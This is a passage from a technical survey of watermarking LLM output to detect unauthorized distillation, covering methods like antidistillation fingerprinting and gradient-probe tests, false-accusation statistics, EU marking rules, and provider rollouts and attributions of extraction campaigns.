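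Hiding the reasoning may also weaken the evidence from a watermark. If a copier uses another model to expand a watermarked summary into a long trace, that model generates most of the words, so little of the teacher's watermark reaches the student. *Watermark Basins* found that even rewriting full traces before training suppressed the signal in the student's answers, although a test using the student's weights could still detect it. The teacher's final answers remain watermarked, but they are usually much shorter than the reasoning.

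Altering the probabilities need not interfere with a watermark in this way, because a distortion-free watermark can draw tokens from any set of probabilities, including those that antidistillation sampling or DOGe produces. A provider could therefore combine either method with such a watermark, and a student that learned little mathematics from the traces might still inherit the watermark. None of these papers tested the combination.

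## 2026: marks designed for the student model

In 2026 several groups designed watermarks around how a student model learns. The green list, Gumbel-max and SynthID-Text were designed to recognize passages, and students inherited their marks by accident. GINSEW and the synonym watermarks were designed to detect copied models, but without modelling how a student learns. Antidistillation sampling favours words that should make a student worse, and a provider can use nearly the same calculation to favour words that will leave a mark in the student.

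*A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) illustrates the difference with models that control robots. Its main watermark is hidden in the random noise from which the model generates each movement, and it leaves no repeated pattern. After a second model had learned to imitate the movements, the detector scored a marked example above an unmarked one 50% to 51% of the time, about what guessing would give. With a cruder mark, which pushed the robot the same way whenever it was in the same state, the figure after imitation was 74% to 87%. The cruder mark is less secret, because outsiders can also find a pattern that repeats.

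### Choosing the words with a proxy student

Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, start from a green list that covers half the vocabulary, with a window of two tokens. An ordinary green list adds the same bonus $\delta$ to the logit of every green token. Their method runs a small proxy model next to the teacher and adds $\lambda\Delta_t$ to the logit of token $t$, where

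$$\Delta_t=q_t\,(g_t-L),\qquad L=\sum_i g_i q_i$$

Here $q_t$ is the proxy's probability for the token, $g_t$ is 1 for green tokens and 0 for red ones, and $L$ is the total probability of the green tokens.

The formula comes from asking which token would raise $L$ the most if the proxy trained on it. An exact answer would need a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary, so Xu and colleagues assume that training can move each logit independently of the others. The answer then reduces to the slope of $L$ with respect to each logit, $q_t(g_t-L)$. They prove that the assumption holds exactly when training changes only the proxy's last layer.

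The "She poured the" example shows how the new rule differs from a green list when the proxy gives the same probabilities as the teacher and $\lambda=5$. If only "coffee" is green, the new rule raises its probability from 30% to 72%, about as much as a green list with $\delta=2$ does. If only "milk" is green, the new rule raises its probability from 10% to just 18%, while the green list raises it to 45%. The experiments used far stronger settings, at which the contrast appears only for rarer words. For example, a green token with a probability of 1%, next to a red one with 99%, rises to 14% under the new rule with $\lambda=140$ and to 80% under a green list with $\delta=6$.

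The tester averages the student's probability of choosing a green token over $n$ contexts with different windows. If the average is $\bar g$, the p-value is at most

$$e^{-2n(\bar g-1/2)^2}$$

so an average of 51% over 100,000 contexts gives $2\times10^{-9}$. With closed-model access, the tester instead has the student write one token after each context, which requires a service that will continue a half-written answer.

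In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered 7,473 school mathematics problems, with Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy. Xu and colleagues set both methods so that the teacher got about two thirds of the problems right. They then trained 100 students on each kind of marked text and 100 on unmarked text. The hardest test used a Llama student, closed-model access and new text from the teacher. At a threshold that none of the unmarked students passed, the new method detected 55% of the marked students and the green list detected 24%. With no false alarms among 100 unmarked students, the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3%.

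The new method also gave a better trade-off for dialogue and code. But the teacher's loss of accuracy is a serious problem. In another experiment, the same teacher got 89% of similar problems right without a mark, though it could write longer answers there. No provider would accept such a loss for all its customers, and Xu and colleagues suggest marking only the responses to requests that look like copying. The copier would then still get unmarked text through accounts that didn't look suspicious. As the marked share of the training data fell, both methods weakened, and at low shares the new one lost its advantage.

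Xu and colleagues compared their method only with the green list. *TextSeal*'s distortion-free marks left very strong traces without making the students less accurate, although the testers had the students' weights and exact training data. I would want Xu's method and *TextSeal*'s compared under the same conditions before concluding that a proxy is worth running.

### Rewriting reasoning traces

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues alter the teacher's finished traces, either to make them less useful for training or to plant a signature.

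For the first purpose, they tried a gradient method and a simple instruction. The gradient method works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. It repeatedly changes the trace's embeddings $E$ in the direction that raises a proxy student's error $\mathcal L$:

$$E^{(k+1)}=\Pi_\epsilon\!\left(E^{(k)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{E}\mathcal L\big)\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ keeps every number within $\epsilon$ of its original value. After ten steps, the software replaces each embedding with the nearest real token. It leaves the final answer alone.

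The instruction method has a second model, gpt-oss-120b, rewrite the trace. To choose the instruction, the researchers had another model propose candidates, trained three proxy students on the traces rewritten under each one, and kept the candidate that reduced the students' performance most. That instruction asked for an "esoteric, formal, and densely technical lexicon". This method worked better than the gradient-based one. The table shows students' accuracy on the GSM8K word problems.

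| Student | Original traces | Rewritten traces | Final answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 30.1% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 57.7% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 74.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |

The teacher's accuracy rose from 88.8% to 91.6% because the larger rewriting model corrected some of its mistakes. A provider protecting its best model has no stronger model to make those corrections. When the rewriter was the same size as the teacher, the teacher scored 88.1% and the 3-billion-parameter student scored 30.2%, still a large loss of accuracy for the copier.

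It isn't clear why the jargon works. Telling the teacher to write that way from the start left students within three percentage points of normal, perhaps because the teacher largely ignored the instruction. The jargon would also hurt customers who read the traces, since the instruction explicitly asks for text that non-specialists can't follow. An AI judge rated the rewritten traces 3.8 out of 5, against 4.0 for the originals, but *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind of rewriting can significantly reduce their quality.

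A simple paraphrasing program made the copier's students even worse, but a better rewriter would probably help. In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) produced a similar jargon style by adjusting the teacher's internal activity. When a 14-billion-parameter model put the traces back into plain language, students could learn from them again.

The signature is an arbitrary association, such as "x137 = 666", which the rewriter works into 10% of the traces. The tester prompts the suspect model with "x137 =" and looks for "666".

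| Student | Detected, 5 queries | Detected, 20 queries | False alarms, 5 queries | False alarms, 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 100% | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 55% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 98% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

This test needs far fewer queries than the closed-model test by Sander and colleagues, which took around 10,000. The teacher scored 91.0% with the signature. In the same comparison, the lexical watermark raised false alarms at least 76% of the time, and the green list went undetected in both Llama students. But 20 short answers are far too few to detect a green list, so that result is weak evidence against it.

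The false alarm rates come from 100 rounds of questions for each type of student, apparently all put to the same unmarked model. They don't measure how often models from other developers would answer "666", a familiar number. A long random target would be safer, and the tester could get a proper p-value by comparing it with targets the provider never used.

I think the signature's visibility is a bigger problem. The training set had roughly 5,200 traces, so about 520 of them contained "x137". A copier who counted unusual strings would find it and could delete those sentences. Ma and colleagues assumed that the copier doesn't know the wording, but the copier has hundreds of examples of it. Any customer who notices the string can also plant it in a competitor's training data without a key or a special attack.

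### Marks that pass through scores

A copier can also use the teacher as a grader. The student writes several answers to each problem, the teacher scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The student never trains on the teacher's text, so a watermark in that text can't carry over to it. *Radioactive Feedback* puts the mark in the scores instead.

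Li and colleagues chose features with two options, either of which can appear in a good answer. For two smaller students, the options differed in form, such as single or double quotation marks in code, or ending a solution with "Therefore" or "So". For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen student, they differed in method: top-down or bottom-up dynamic programming, two ways of checking whether parts of a graph are connected, direct counting or inclusion–exclusion, and geometry with or without coordinates.

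The provider's code is a list of four signs, one for each feature. Let $c$ be the sign for the feature that a problem tests, and let $\phi$ be $+1$ or $-1$ depending on which side the answer takes. If the answer's ordinary score $r_0$ is at least 60 out of 100, the grader returns

$$r=r_0+5\,c\,\phi$$

and keeps the result between 0 and 100. Two correct proofs that each deserve 80 come back as 85 and 75. The gap between two answers can change by at most 10 points, so a clearly better answer still wins. The grader is itself a language model following this rule as an instruction, however, so it may not apply the rule exactly.

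When the code had a single feature, students trained on marked scores chose the favoured side 6 to 65 percentage points more often than students trained on ordinary scores. With all four features, the difference was 7.6 to 15.4 points across nine pairings of student and grader. The preference for certain methods also appeared on problems from datasets the student hadn't trained on. The marked scores barely affected accuracy.

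To test a suspect, Li and colleagues ask it $n$ new problems and compute

$$T=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,c_i\,\phi_i$$

where $a_i$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and $\phi_i$ is 0 if the answer takes neither side. They rank the suspect among 100 reference students, half trained on ordinary scores and half on a different mark. All eight marked students scored above every reference, which gives each a p-value of 1/101. None of 40 students from other model families crossed the threshold.

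With 100 references, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, which is weak evidence if the provider screens many models. Stronger evidence would take thousands of references, each requiring a full training run. Even with 100, the grader had to score 16 to 20 million answers. The references also shared a starting model and training data with the marked students, but a tester would rarely know either for a competitor's closed model. Four two-way choices allow only 16 codes, so an unrelated model could easily have the same preferences.

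Further training weakened the student's preference for one closing word more than its preference for certain methods. After 1,024 steps of fine-tuning on conversations, the closing-word preference fell from 43.6 to 39.2 points on one set of problems and from 64.9 to 58.4 on another. The method preference, which only targeted removal had weakened much, rose to 18.7 points when the student continued training with ordinary scores from a different grader. Li and colleagues didn't repeat the detection test after targeted removal. They also didn't test a copier who averages scores from several graders, which would shrink the five-point adjustment.

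### Reaching a different student

A provider doesn't know which model a copier will train, so a mark tuned on a proxy may not transfer. The evidence so far is fairly encouraging. Ma and colleagues always used a different model for the proxy than for the student. Xu and colleagues' method still beat the green list on a Llama student when the tester used new text. When the tester had the copier's exact training data, the method kept its advantage for dialogue and did about equally well for code, but on the mathematics problems it was better only if the student was the same model as the proxy. The students in both studies had at most 8 billion parameters, though, and a company copying a leading model would train a far larger model.

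Marks that depend on a teacher's internal workings look less promising. *How To Catch a Distilled Model* (2026) fine-tunes a teacher so that certain words become slightly more or less likely whenever one of 32 chosen neurons is active. A smaller student from the same model family clearly inherited the signature when trained to copy the teacher's probabilities. When the student trained on text alone, the p-values were 0.01 and 0.04, which did not meet the post's threshold. Research on subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from unrelated text, also gives reason for doubt. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect is most consistent when both models derive from the same model, although it can transfer between different models if the prompts cover many subjects.

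*Asking Back* uses a habit that any model can learn as its mark: ending answers with a follow-up question. The teacher, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, did this in 91% of its answers. Students from three other model families did it in 81%, 74% and 41% of theirs. When only about a fifth of the training answers ended this way, the students still did it 16% to 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for students of an unmarked teacher. Twenty people who chatted with versions of the teacher rated those with the habit about the same as the one without it.

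A copier could remove this mark with one line of code that deletes the last sentence of any answer ending in a question mark. The low rates in unmarked students may also be misleading, because all the students started as base models, which had no assistant training. Many commercial chatbots already ask follow-up questions, so a tester who expected a rate below 2% from unmarked models could wrongly flag one as distilled.

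## 2024–2026: testing a model from its answers alone, and the risk of a false accusation

A company that sells access to a copied model has little reason to publish the weights. If it also collected the teacher's outputs through many accounts, the teacher's provider can't tell which answers the company took. Detection is then unsupervised with closed-model access, so the provider can only question the suspect model and look for its own watermark in the answers.

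Much of the strongest evidence for radioactivity, such as *TextSeal*'s very small p-values, comes from easier conditions than testing a closed model from its answers alone. For that harder case, *Watermark Basins* (October 2026) introduced an alternative to the test by Sander and colleagues.

### Where counting tokens fails

The older test counts favoured tokens only when they follow a watermark window that also occurs in the teacher's marked text. The test is weaker with longer windows, which recur less often, and with traces collected at a low temperature, which contain less of the mark.

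Detection also depends on the teacher. *Watermark Basins* trained the same type of student on text from different teachers, with a three-token window. At a false positive rate of 5%, token counting caught 93% of the students of Llama-3.1-8B but only 18% of the students of gpt-oss-120B. More varied text gives this test less evidence, and the gpt-oss students repeated themselves less. Repeats made up 65% of their two-word sequences, compared with 92% for the Llama students.

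Asking more questions doesn't solve the problem. In the experiments, token counting did best within the first 500,000 tokens and then got worse, whereas the evidence would keep growing with the number of tokens if the student's bias were constant. The test scores each combination of window and token only once, so it soon uses up the common windows, where students learn the most. The rarer combinations that follow mostly add noise.

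### Turning answers into gradients

*Watermark Basins* began with an experiment on weights. The researchers fine-tuned one base model on marked traces and another copy of it on unmarked traces from the same teacher. Both copies learned mathematics, which changed their weights in a similar direction. The researchers subtracted this shared change from the marked student's total change and attributed the rest to the watermark. (Two sets of traces would differ a little even without a watermark, so some of the remainder may have other causes.)

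They then shifted the marked student's weights by hand. A small step along the watermark direction erased the trace, but the trace survived much larger steps along the direction of ordinary learning. The "basin" is the long, narrow region where the trace remains detectable. The published map covers one student and one key.

A tester with closed-model access can't see the suspect's weights. The new test therefore runs the suspect's answers through a separate small model, the probe:

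1. The tester briefly trains the probe on about 450 unmarked answers from the teacher, then freezes it.
2. The suspect answers 1,900 questions on the subject the tester wants to check. The tester keeps the first 512 tokens of each answer.
3. For each question $x$ and answer $y$, the tester computes the gradient

$$g(x,y)=\nabla_{\theta}\log p_{\theta}(y\mid x)$$

where $\theta$ are the probe's adjustable weights. The gradient lists how each weight would have to change to make the answer more likely. The average over all the answers is $\Delta_{\text{sus}}$.

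4. The teacher answers 512 other questions under the provider's real key, and again under each of 999 decoy keys that the provider has never used. The tester computes an average gradient $\Delta_k$ for each key $k$.
5. The tester removes the directions in which unmarked models commonly vary, because all the gradients mainly reflect the subject and the format of the answers. The researchers found 100 such directions using answers from 43 public models. If the columns of $U$ are these directions, what remains of each gradient is

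$$\widetilde\Delta=(I-UU^{\top})\,\Delta$$

6. The score for each key is the cosine of the angle between the suspect's remaining gradient and the key's:

$$S(k)=\cos\big(\widetilde\Delta_{\text{sus}},\widetilde\Delta_k\big)$$

Suppose the real key favours "coffee" after "poured the". Training the probe on the teacher's marked text would push it slightly towards "coffee". If a student has learned the same bias, training the probe on the student's answers would push it the same way. One such bias is far too weak to notice, but thousands of them add up to a direction that differs from key to key.

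The test doesn't look up which tokens the key favours, so it works with any watermark whose key the provider can change. With a three-token window and a 0.1% false positive rate, it detected all students of teachers watermarked with Gumbel-max, 78% of those whose teachers used SynthID-Text and 34% of those whose teachers used a green list. The researchers didn't try the four-token window that Google DeepMind recommends for SynthID-Text.

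### Ranking the real key against decoys

The size of $S(k)$ means little by itself, since a score that is high for one suspect may be ordinary for another. The tester therefore ranks the real key $k^*$ among $M$ decoys, using the same formula as for random marks in documents:

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{j:\,S(k_j)\ge S(k^*)\}}{M+1}$$

If four of 999 decoys score at least as high as the real key, $p$ is 5/1,000. If none does, $p$ is 1/1,000, the lowest possible value however much text the tester collects. A $p$ of 0.001 therefore requires at least 999 decoys, and 0.01 requires at least 99.

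The formula is valid here because the provider drew the real key at random in the same way as the decoys. Unlike the 2024 test, it doesn't assume that tokens are independent, so it needs no special rules for repeated phrases.

Generating and processing the text for each key takes about 27 minutes on one GPU, so all 1,000 keys take about 450 GPU-hours. The provider can reuse the results for every suspect, and testing each additional suspect takes about 1.6 GPU-hours.

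Other researchers use decoy models instead of decoy keys. *Poster* fine-tuned 50 models on a teacher's reasoning and another 50 on reference answers, then measured how well each predicted the teacher's reasoning on 500 questions. The two groups separated perfectly, and the method needs no watermark. But with 50 innocent models, the p-value can't go below 1/51, and reaching 0.001 would require training 999. The tester also needs the copier's queries. None of the innocent models had learned from another teacher's reasoning, so it's unclear whether the test would correctly find a suspect innocent if it had. Decoy keys avoid this problem because the test compares different keys on the same suspect.

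### How many copies the new test finds

The main experiment used 24 types of student, ranging from 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters. For each window length, the researchers trained 50 students of each type, 1,200 in all, on mathematical reasoning traces marked with TextSeal. The table shows the share of students that each test detected.

| Window | False positive rate | New test | Token counting |
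|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 1% | 86% | 52% |
| 1 token | 0.1% | 79% | 29% |
| 2 tokens | 1% | 78% | 29% |
| 2 tokens | 0.1% | 66% | 12% |
| 3 tokens | 1% | 65% | 7% |
| 3 tokens | 0.1% | 45% | 1.3% |

The comparison slightly understates token counting, which works better when it gives more weight to positions where the teacher had several plausible next words. In a smaller experiment with a one-token window, this weighting raised the detection rate from 28% to 60% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. With a three-token window, the rate stayed at 2%, so the new test keeps its advantage at long windows.

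*Watermark Basins* concludes that the students the new test misses are mostly ones that failed to learn mathematics, and so a copier can escape detection only by giving up the ability it wanted to copy. The smallest students fit this explanation, but Qwen3-8B-Base doesn't. It got 87% of school mathematics problems right, yet at the strictest setting with a three-token window, the test caught only 24% of its copies, compared with 92% for the chat version of the same model.

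Other marks may be easier to find in answers. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) marks models built from many specialized sub-networks, called experts, by favouring certain tokens whenever the text activates particular experts. After an ordinary student had trained on 40,000 marked passages, the detector flagged about 80% of its texts, compared with 1.3% to 1.4% for students of unmarked teachers. At those rates, a handful of texts would be strong evidence. But the paper tested only one control student for each teacher, so it provides little evidence of how often the detector would flag models from other developers.

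### What the copier did, and what the tester asks

The new test needs few answers. With windows of one or two tokens, it detected every student in a group of 100 after about 600,000 tokens, or roughly 110 long answers, at a false positive rate of 1%. With windows of three tokens, it was within 8 percentage points of its best result after the same number of tokens. For Li and colleagues' mark in a grader's scores, 400 queries were also enough to separate the marked students from the reference models.

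The share of marked training data is a more serious limit. With a three-token window, the new test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the 1,900 traces carried the mark, and it detected more than 90% of students only when at least 75% of the traces were marked. The training method mattered almost as much. The students were trained using LoRA with unusually large added matrices, of rank 512. At rank 16, the test detected only 16% of students, even though all the traces carried the mark.

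The tester also has to ask about the right subject. The next results again use a three-token window and a 1% false positive rate, and every student model was trained on the same collection of mathematics problems.

| Source of the tester's questions | Students detected |
|---|---|
| New problems from the same collection | 83% |
| MATH, another set of hard problems | 38% |
| GSM8K, school-level problems | 10% |
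| Programming | 4% |
| General conversation | 1% |

A tester who suspected copying in mathematics but asked school-level questions would miss most of these student models. A negative result on one subject is therefore weak evidence about the others.

The subject comparison used a neutral system prompt, while the main experiment used the same prompt that the copier had used for training, which a real tester is unlikely to know. The choice of prompt makes a large difference at strict thresholds. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test caught 45% of students with the neutral prompt and 88% of apparently the same type of student with the matching one. The main experiment also caught 45%, averaged over all 24 types, but it used the matching prompt, so that figure is probably too optimistic for a real investigation.

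Later training can defeat the test. After reinforcement learning, which hardly changed the weights, the test with a three-token window still caught at least 93% of students at a 1% false positive rate. But after fine-tuning on 1,900 unmarked traces about code and science, it caught only 1% or 2% at any window length, fewer than token counting did with a one-token window. The fine-tuning raised the students' scores in school mathematics by 1 to 5 percentage points but lowered their scores on harder problems by 1 to 4 points. A copier might easily do it without meaning to hide anything.

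*Watermark Basins* argues that such students never leave the basin, because an open-model test still flagged most of them. But that test used the copier's own training traces, and the paper acknowledges in an appendix that the result shows only that the students still remembered those traces. On new questions, the test's detection rate fell by 41 to 87 points. It is still unclear whether much of the watermark remains in the weights after such training.

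### When few suspects are guilty

Suppose a provider tests 1,000 models, of which 20 are copies. If $\beta$ is the test's power, $\alpha$ its false positive rate and $\pi$ the share of suspects that are copies, here 2%, the share of accusations that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta+(1-\pi)\alpha}$$

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, either test will wrongly flag about one of the 980 innocent models, but the tests differ in how many copies they find.

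| Test | Window | Copies flagged | Innocent models flagged | Correct accusations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New test | 1 token | 15.8 | 1.0 | 94% |
| Token counting | 1 token | 5.8 | 1.0 | 86% |
| New test | 3 tokens | 9.0 | 1.0 | 90% |
| Token counting | 3 tokens | 0.3 | 1.0 | 21% |

With a three-token window, a positive result from token counting at a p-value of 0.001 is more likely to be wrong than right, while a positive result from the new test at the same p-value is right nine times out of ten. A p-value measures only how often innocent models would produce such a result, so a tester also needs to know how often the test detects copies.

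The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If only two of the 1,000 models were copies, the new test would flag about 0.9 copies and one innocent model. If there were 20 copies but the provider accepted a 1% false positive rate, it would flag 13 copies and about ten innocent models. If there were still 20 copies but later training or a poor choice of questions reduced the test's power from 45% to 5%, it would flag one copy and one innocent model.

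### One key and many tests

The rank formula guarantees the false positive rate only on average over all the keys the provider might have drawn, but the provider has only one. *Watermark Basins* checked 1,000 keys against 43 unmarked models, each at three temperatures. At a nominal false positive rate of 5%, the median key flagged 4.3% of these cases. One key in ten flagged about 10% or more, and the worst flagged 23% to 26%, depending on the window. In a sample this small, chance alone could produce a worst key that flags about 13.5%, so some keys do give more false alarms than others.

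An unlucky key would produce false accusations in groups. If the real false positive rate were five times the nominal one, the example with 20 copies and a three-token window would produce about five false accusations alongside the nine correct ones. Testing keys on unmarked models beforehand would help, but 43 models are too few to confirm a rate of 1 in 1,000, which would require thousands of models.

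Repeated testing creates more chances for error. If a tester runs $n$ independent tests on an innocent model and reports the best result, the chance of a false alarm is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^n$$

If five subjects are tested independently at the 1% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 4.9%. The tester should either choose the subject, questions, probe and threshold before seeing the suspect's answers or correct for all the tests. One legitimate correction is to combine every result by Fisher's method, as Sander and colleagues did for several languages.

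To screen 1,000 models and keep the chance of accusing even one innocent model below about 1%, the provider would need a threshold of 0.00001 for each. That takes 99,999 decoys, or around 45,000 GPU-hours. The provider would use less computation by treating the first test as a screen and then checking the accounts and training data behind the ten or so models it flags. Asking a flagged model another 1,900 questions under the same key is not an independent check, because the test will probably flag a model again if its ordinary writing happens to suit the key.

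### A real trace with an innocent explanation

In all of these errors, the test finds a trace that isn't there. But a model may also really have learned the provider's watermark even though its developer copied nothing from the provider.

A dataset that someone else made is the hardest case. As Sander and colleagues point out, developers have often trained on instructions and answers that other people generated with commercial chatbots. A developer who downloads 1,900 marked reasoning traces and fine-tunes on them ends up with the same student model as a copier who collected them directly, so no test of the model can tell the two developers apart. The watermark doesn't help identify who obtained the text either, because it contains nothing about the user or organization, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026).

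Ordinary use also produces marked text that people may not think of as Claude's. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* gives translation and proofreading as reasons why a detected mark is "not fully conclusive". A company that has Claude translate its own manuals and then trains a model on the translations is training on text in which Claude chose every word. The trace would look the same if the provider had expressly permitted the training.

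A model that inherits a mark can pass it on to another model. *BitMark* (2025) presents this as an advantage for image generators, because the owner can trace material that did not come directly from its own model, but indirect inheritance also complicates an accusation.

The web is a more diffuse source. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated from 5.1 million pages that 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited in August 2026, and that the share was rising by about 8 percentage points a year. One provider's marked text is a much smaller share, because the estimate covers every AI model and includes years of text from before Claude had a watermark. AI text was less common on the best-connected sites (11.6% of pages) than on the least connected (27.5%), so a developer who favours well-known sites would collect less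 of it.

If a quarter of one year's growth carried the same provider's mark, the mark would be on 2% of all pages. The new test found nothing in students with a three-token window when 10% or less of their traces were marked, which suggests that 2% wouldn't trigger it. But those students were trained on only 1,900 traces. In a trillion tokens of web text, 2% is 20 billion marked tokens, over 100 times as many as in Gu and colleagues' largest experiment, where the signal was still getting stronger as the data grew. All of their text was marked, so it's hard to say what would happen with the same mark spread thinly through a web crawl.

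The benchmark experiments suggest that the marked share of the training text doesn't alone determine whether a watermark can be detected. Marked questions made up roughly 0.01% of the text in both experiments. Rastogi and colleagues found no trace by counting favoured tokens, while Sander and colleagues found a clear one with a stronger watermark and more marked tokens. Both teams had the model's weights and knew exactly which text to look for, so neither result shows what a provider would find in the answers of a model trained on the open web.

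The false positive rates in *Watermark Basins* don't cover this risk, because none of the 43 unmarked models had seen any text marked with the keys. To measure it, a provider could test how strong a trace appears in models that other companies trained on web data from the same period. This would show whether the suspect's trace is stronger than ordinary exposure produces, while decoy keys only show whether the suspect has a trace of the real key. It may also help to check which subjects the trace appears in. A trace found only in advanced mathematics is hard to blame on general web text, though it could still come from a public collection of mathematics solutions.

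## 2022–2026: what AI providers decided about marking text

A provider can look for its watermark in a competitor's model only if it has marked its own text. Aaronson designed the Gumbel-max watermark at OpenAI in 2022, but OpenAI didn't announce a watermark for ChatGPT's text until October 2026. A European law about labelling AI content prompted both that decision and Anthropic's, two months earlier.

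### OpenAI holds back and Google goes first

OpenAI said in August 2024 that people could defeat its text watermark by having another model reword the text. It also worried that watermarking might stigmatize people who use AI to write in a second language. According to the newsletter God of Prompt, the Wall Street Journal reported that false positives and competitive risk were among the reasons for OpenAI's delay in releasing the watermark. If only one provider watermarks its text, customers who dislike watermarking can switch to another provider.

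Google watermarked Gemini's text with SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues described in 2024. Google DeepMind also released the software through Hugging Face so that other developers could mark their models' text. In a post written before the EU finalized its code of practice on marking AI content, the blogger mvidmar described Google as the only company with a text watermark in production.

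### The EU's marking rule

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark outputs so that software can detect that AI generated or altered them. The rule took effect on August 2, 2026. Providers had until December 2 to make older models comply, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*.

A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how companies can comply. Anthropic signed it in July and counts around 190 signatories. OpenAI contributed to the Code. According to mvidmar, the second draft stated that no single marking technique is enough and called for combining metadata, watermarks and central logging or fingerprinting. Providers that keep such logs would also have better records for supervised detection.

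In a May 2026 study of text marking, the European Commission (2026) judged techniques partly by how hard the mark is for others to learn and forge. This criterion makes sense for a labelling law, but it conflicts with detecting distillation, which works only if a student model can learn the mark. A provider that followed it might choose a long watermark window or several keys, and either would leave a fainter trace in student models.

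### Claude's watermark

Anthropic planned to mark text from new Claude models with a version of SynthID-Text. It first disclosed this by updating a help page, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, and explained its plans in a post on August 14, 2026. Users can't turn the mark off, and Anthropic applies it worldwide because the company has no durable way to limit it by region.

By early December, Anthropic listed 19 Claude models with text watermarks, including many released before August. The watermark is also present when customers use these models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

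Anthropic says its purpose is to comply with the AI Act, and neither the post nor the help page mentions distillation. But a mark applied to output in every region and for every account would also be in the text that copiers collect, even if they use many fake accounts.

For six of the older models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic warns that the text may not reliably carry the watermark if the customer changes the temperature or two related sampling settings. A copier could change these settings to collect text with little or no mark. Anthropic also says it will keep evaluating ways to limit the mark by region. If it limited the mark to the EU, copiers elsewhere would get unmarked text.

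The number of preceding tokens that the watermark depends on may matter more. Anthropic says only that the watermark depends on the key and "a few words that come before". If it uses the four tokens that Google DeepMind recommends, student models will probably pick up very little of the watermark.

### OpenAI's textGrain

OpenAI announced its own watermark, textGrain, on October 5, 2026. Li Xiang (李翔), the first author of its technical report, explained the method to Fan Xiaoli (樊晓丽, 2026) for the China Science Daily article *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. In Li's simplified example, a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. The average over all keys is still 50%, so the watermark is distortion-free in the sense used here.

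Under any one key, however, the choice is less random. TextGrain measures this loss by entropy and keeps it within a set budget. A choice between two equally likely words has 1 bit of entropy, and a 70–30 choice has about 0.88 bits, so the watermark in Li's example removes 12% of the randomness. Gumbel-max would remove all of it, because the key and window completely determine the word. A student should therefore inherit less from textGrain with a small budget than from Gumbel-max with the same window, since the bias it can learn is smaller.

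In OpenAI's tests on psychology text, the detector recognized about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%. It did much worse on mathematics. Fan reports that detection of 400-token passages fell from 92% to 66% when 10% of the words were replaced with synonyms, and to 17% when 25% were replaced. Li expects the watermark to catch mainly people who copy and paste AI text without editing it.

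OpenAI's rollout is much narrower than Anthropic's. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU would get marked text over the following weeks. API customers anywhere can turn on the watermark for some models, but it is off by default. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

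This may be enough for a labelling law, but it offers almost no protection against distillation. A copier who collects text through the API can leave the watermark off, and one who uses ChatGPT can avoid it by working from outside the EU.

### Does anyone test other companies' models?

Meta's researchers have been the most explicit about using a watermark against copiers. They published *TextSeal* and its code in May 2026 and named detecting unauthorized distillation as one of its uses. But their experiments used student models they had trained themselves and didn't test a competitor's product. *TextSeal2*, a follow-up design, appeared in October 2026. Microsoft distributes marked text from another company's model, Claude, through its Foundry service, and OpenAI is also working with cloud partners on watermarks for its models.

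No provider appears to have said publicly that it tests other companies' models for its own watermark, though a company might keep such tests secret to avoid warning copiers. OpenAI's detector checks whether a passage contains an OpenAI watermark, and Anthropic also describes its detector as a check on a piece of text. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the company's defences against distillation at length. It lists account metadata, classifiers, summarized reasoning, restrictions on edited conversations and identity checks, but not the watermark.

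### How Anthropic traced the copying

Anthropic has publicly attributed several large extraction campaigns to named laboratories, using evidence about accounts and requests. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000).

Anthropic linked the accounts to these companies through IP addresses, request metadata (information that accompanies a request, as opposed to its text), technical infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. Some of the evidence was quite specific:

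- DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Metadata led Anthropic to particular researchers at the laboratory.
- Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff.
- MiniMax's activity fitted its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

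In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges from May to July to Alibaba. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

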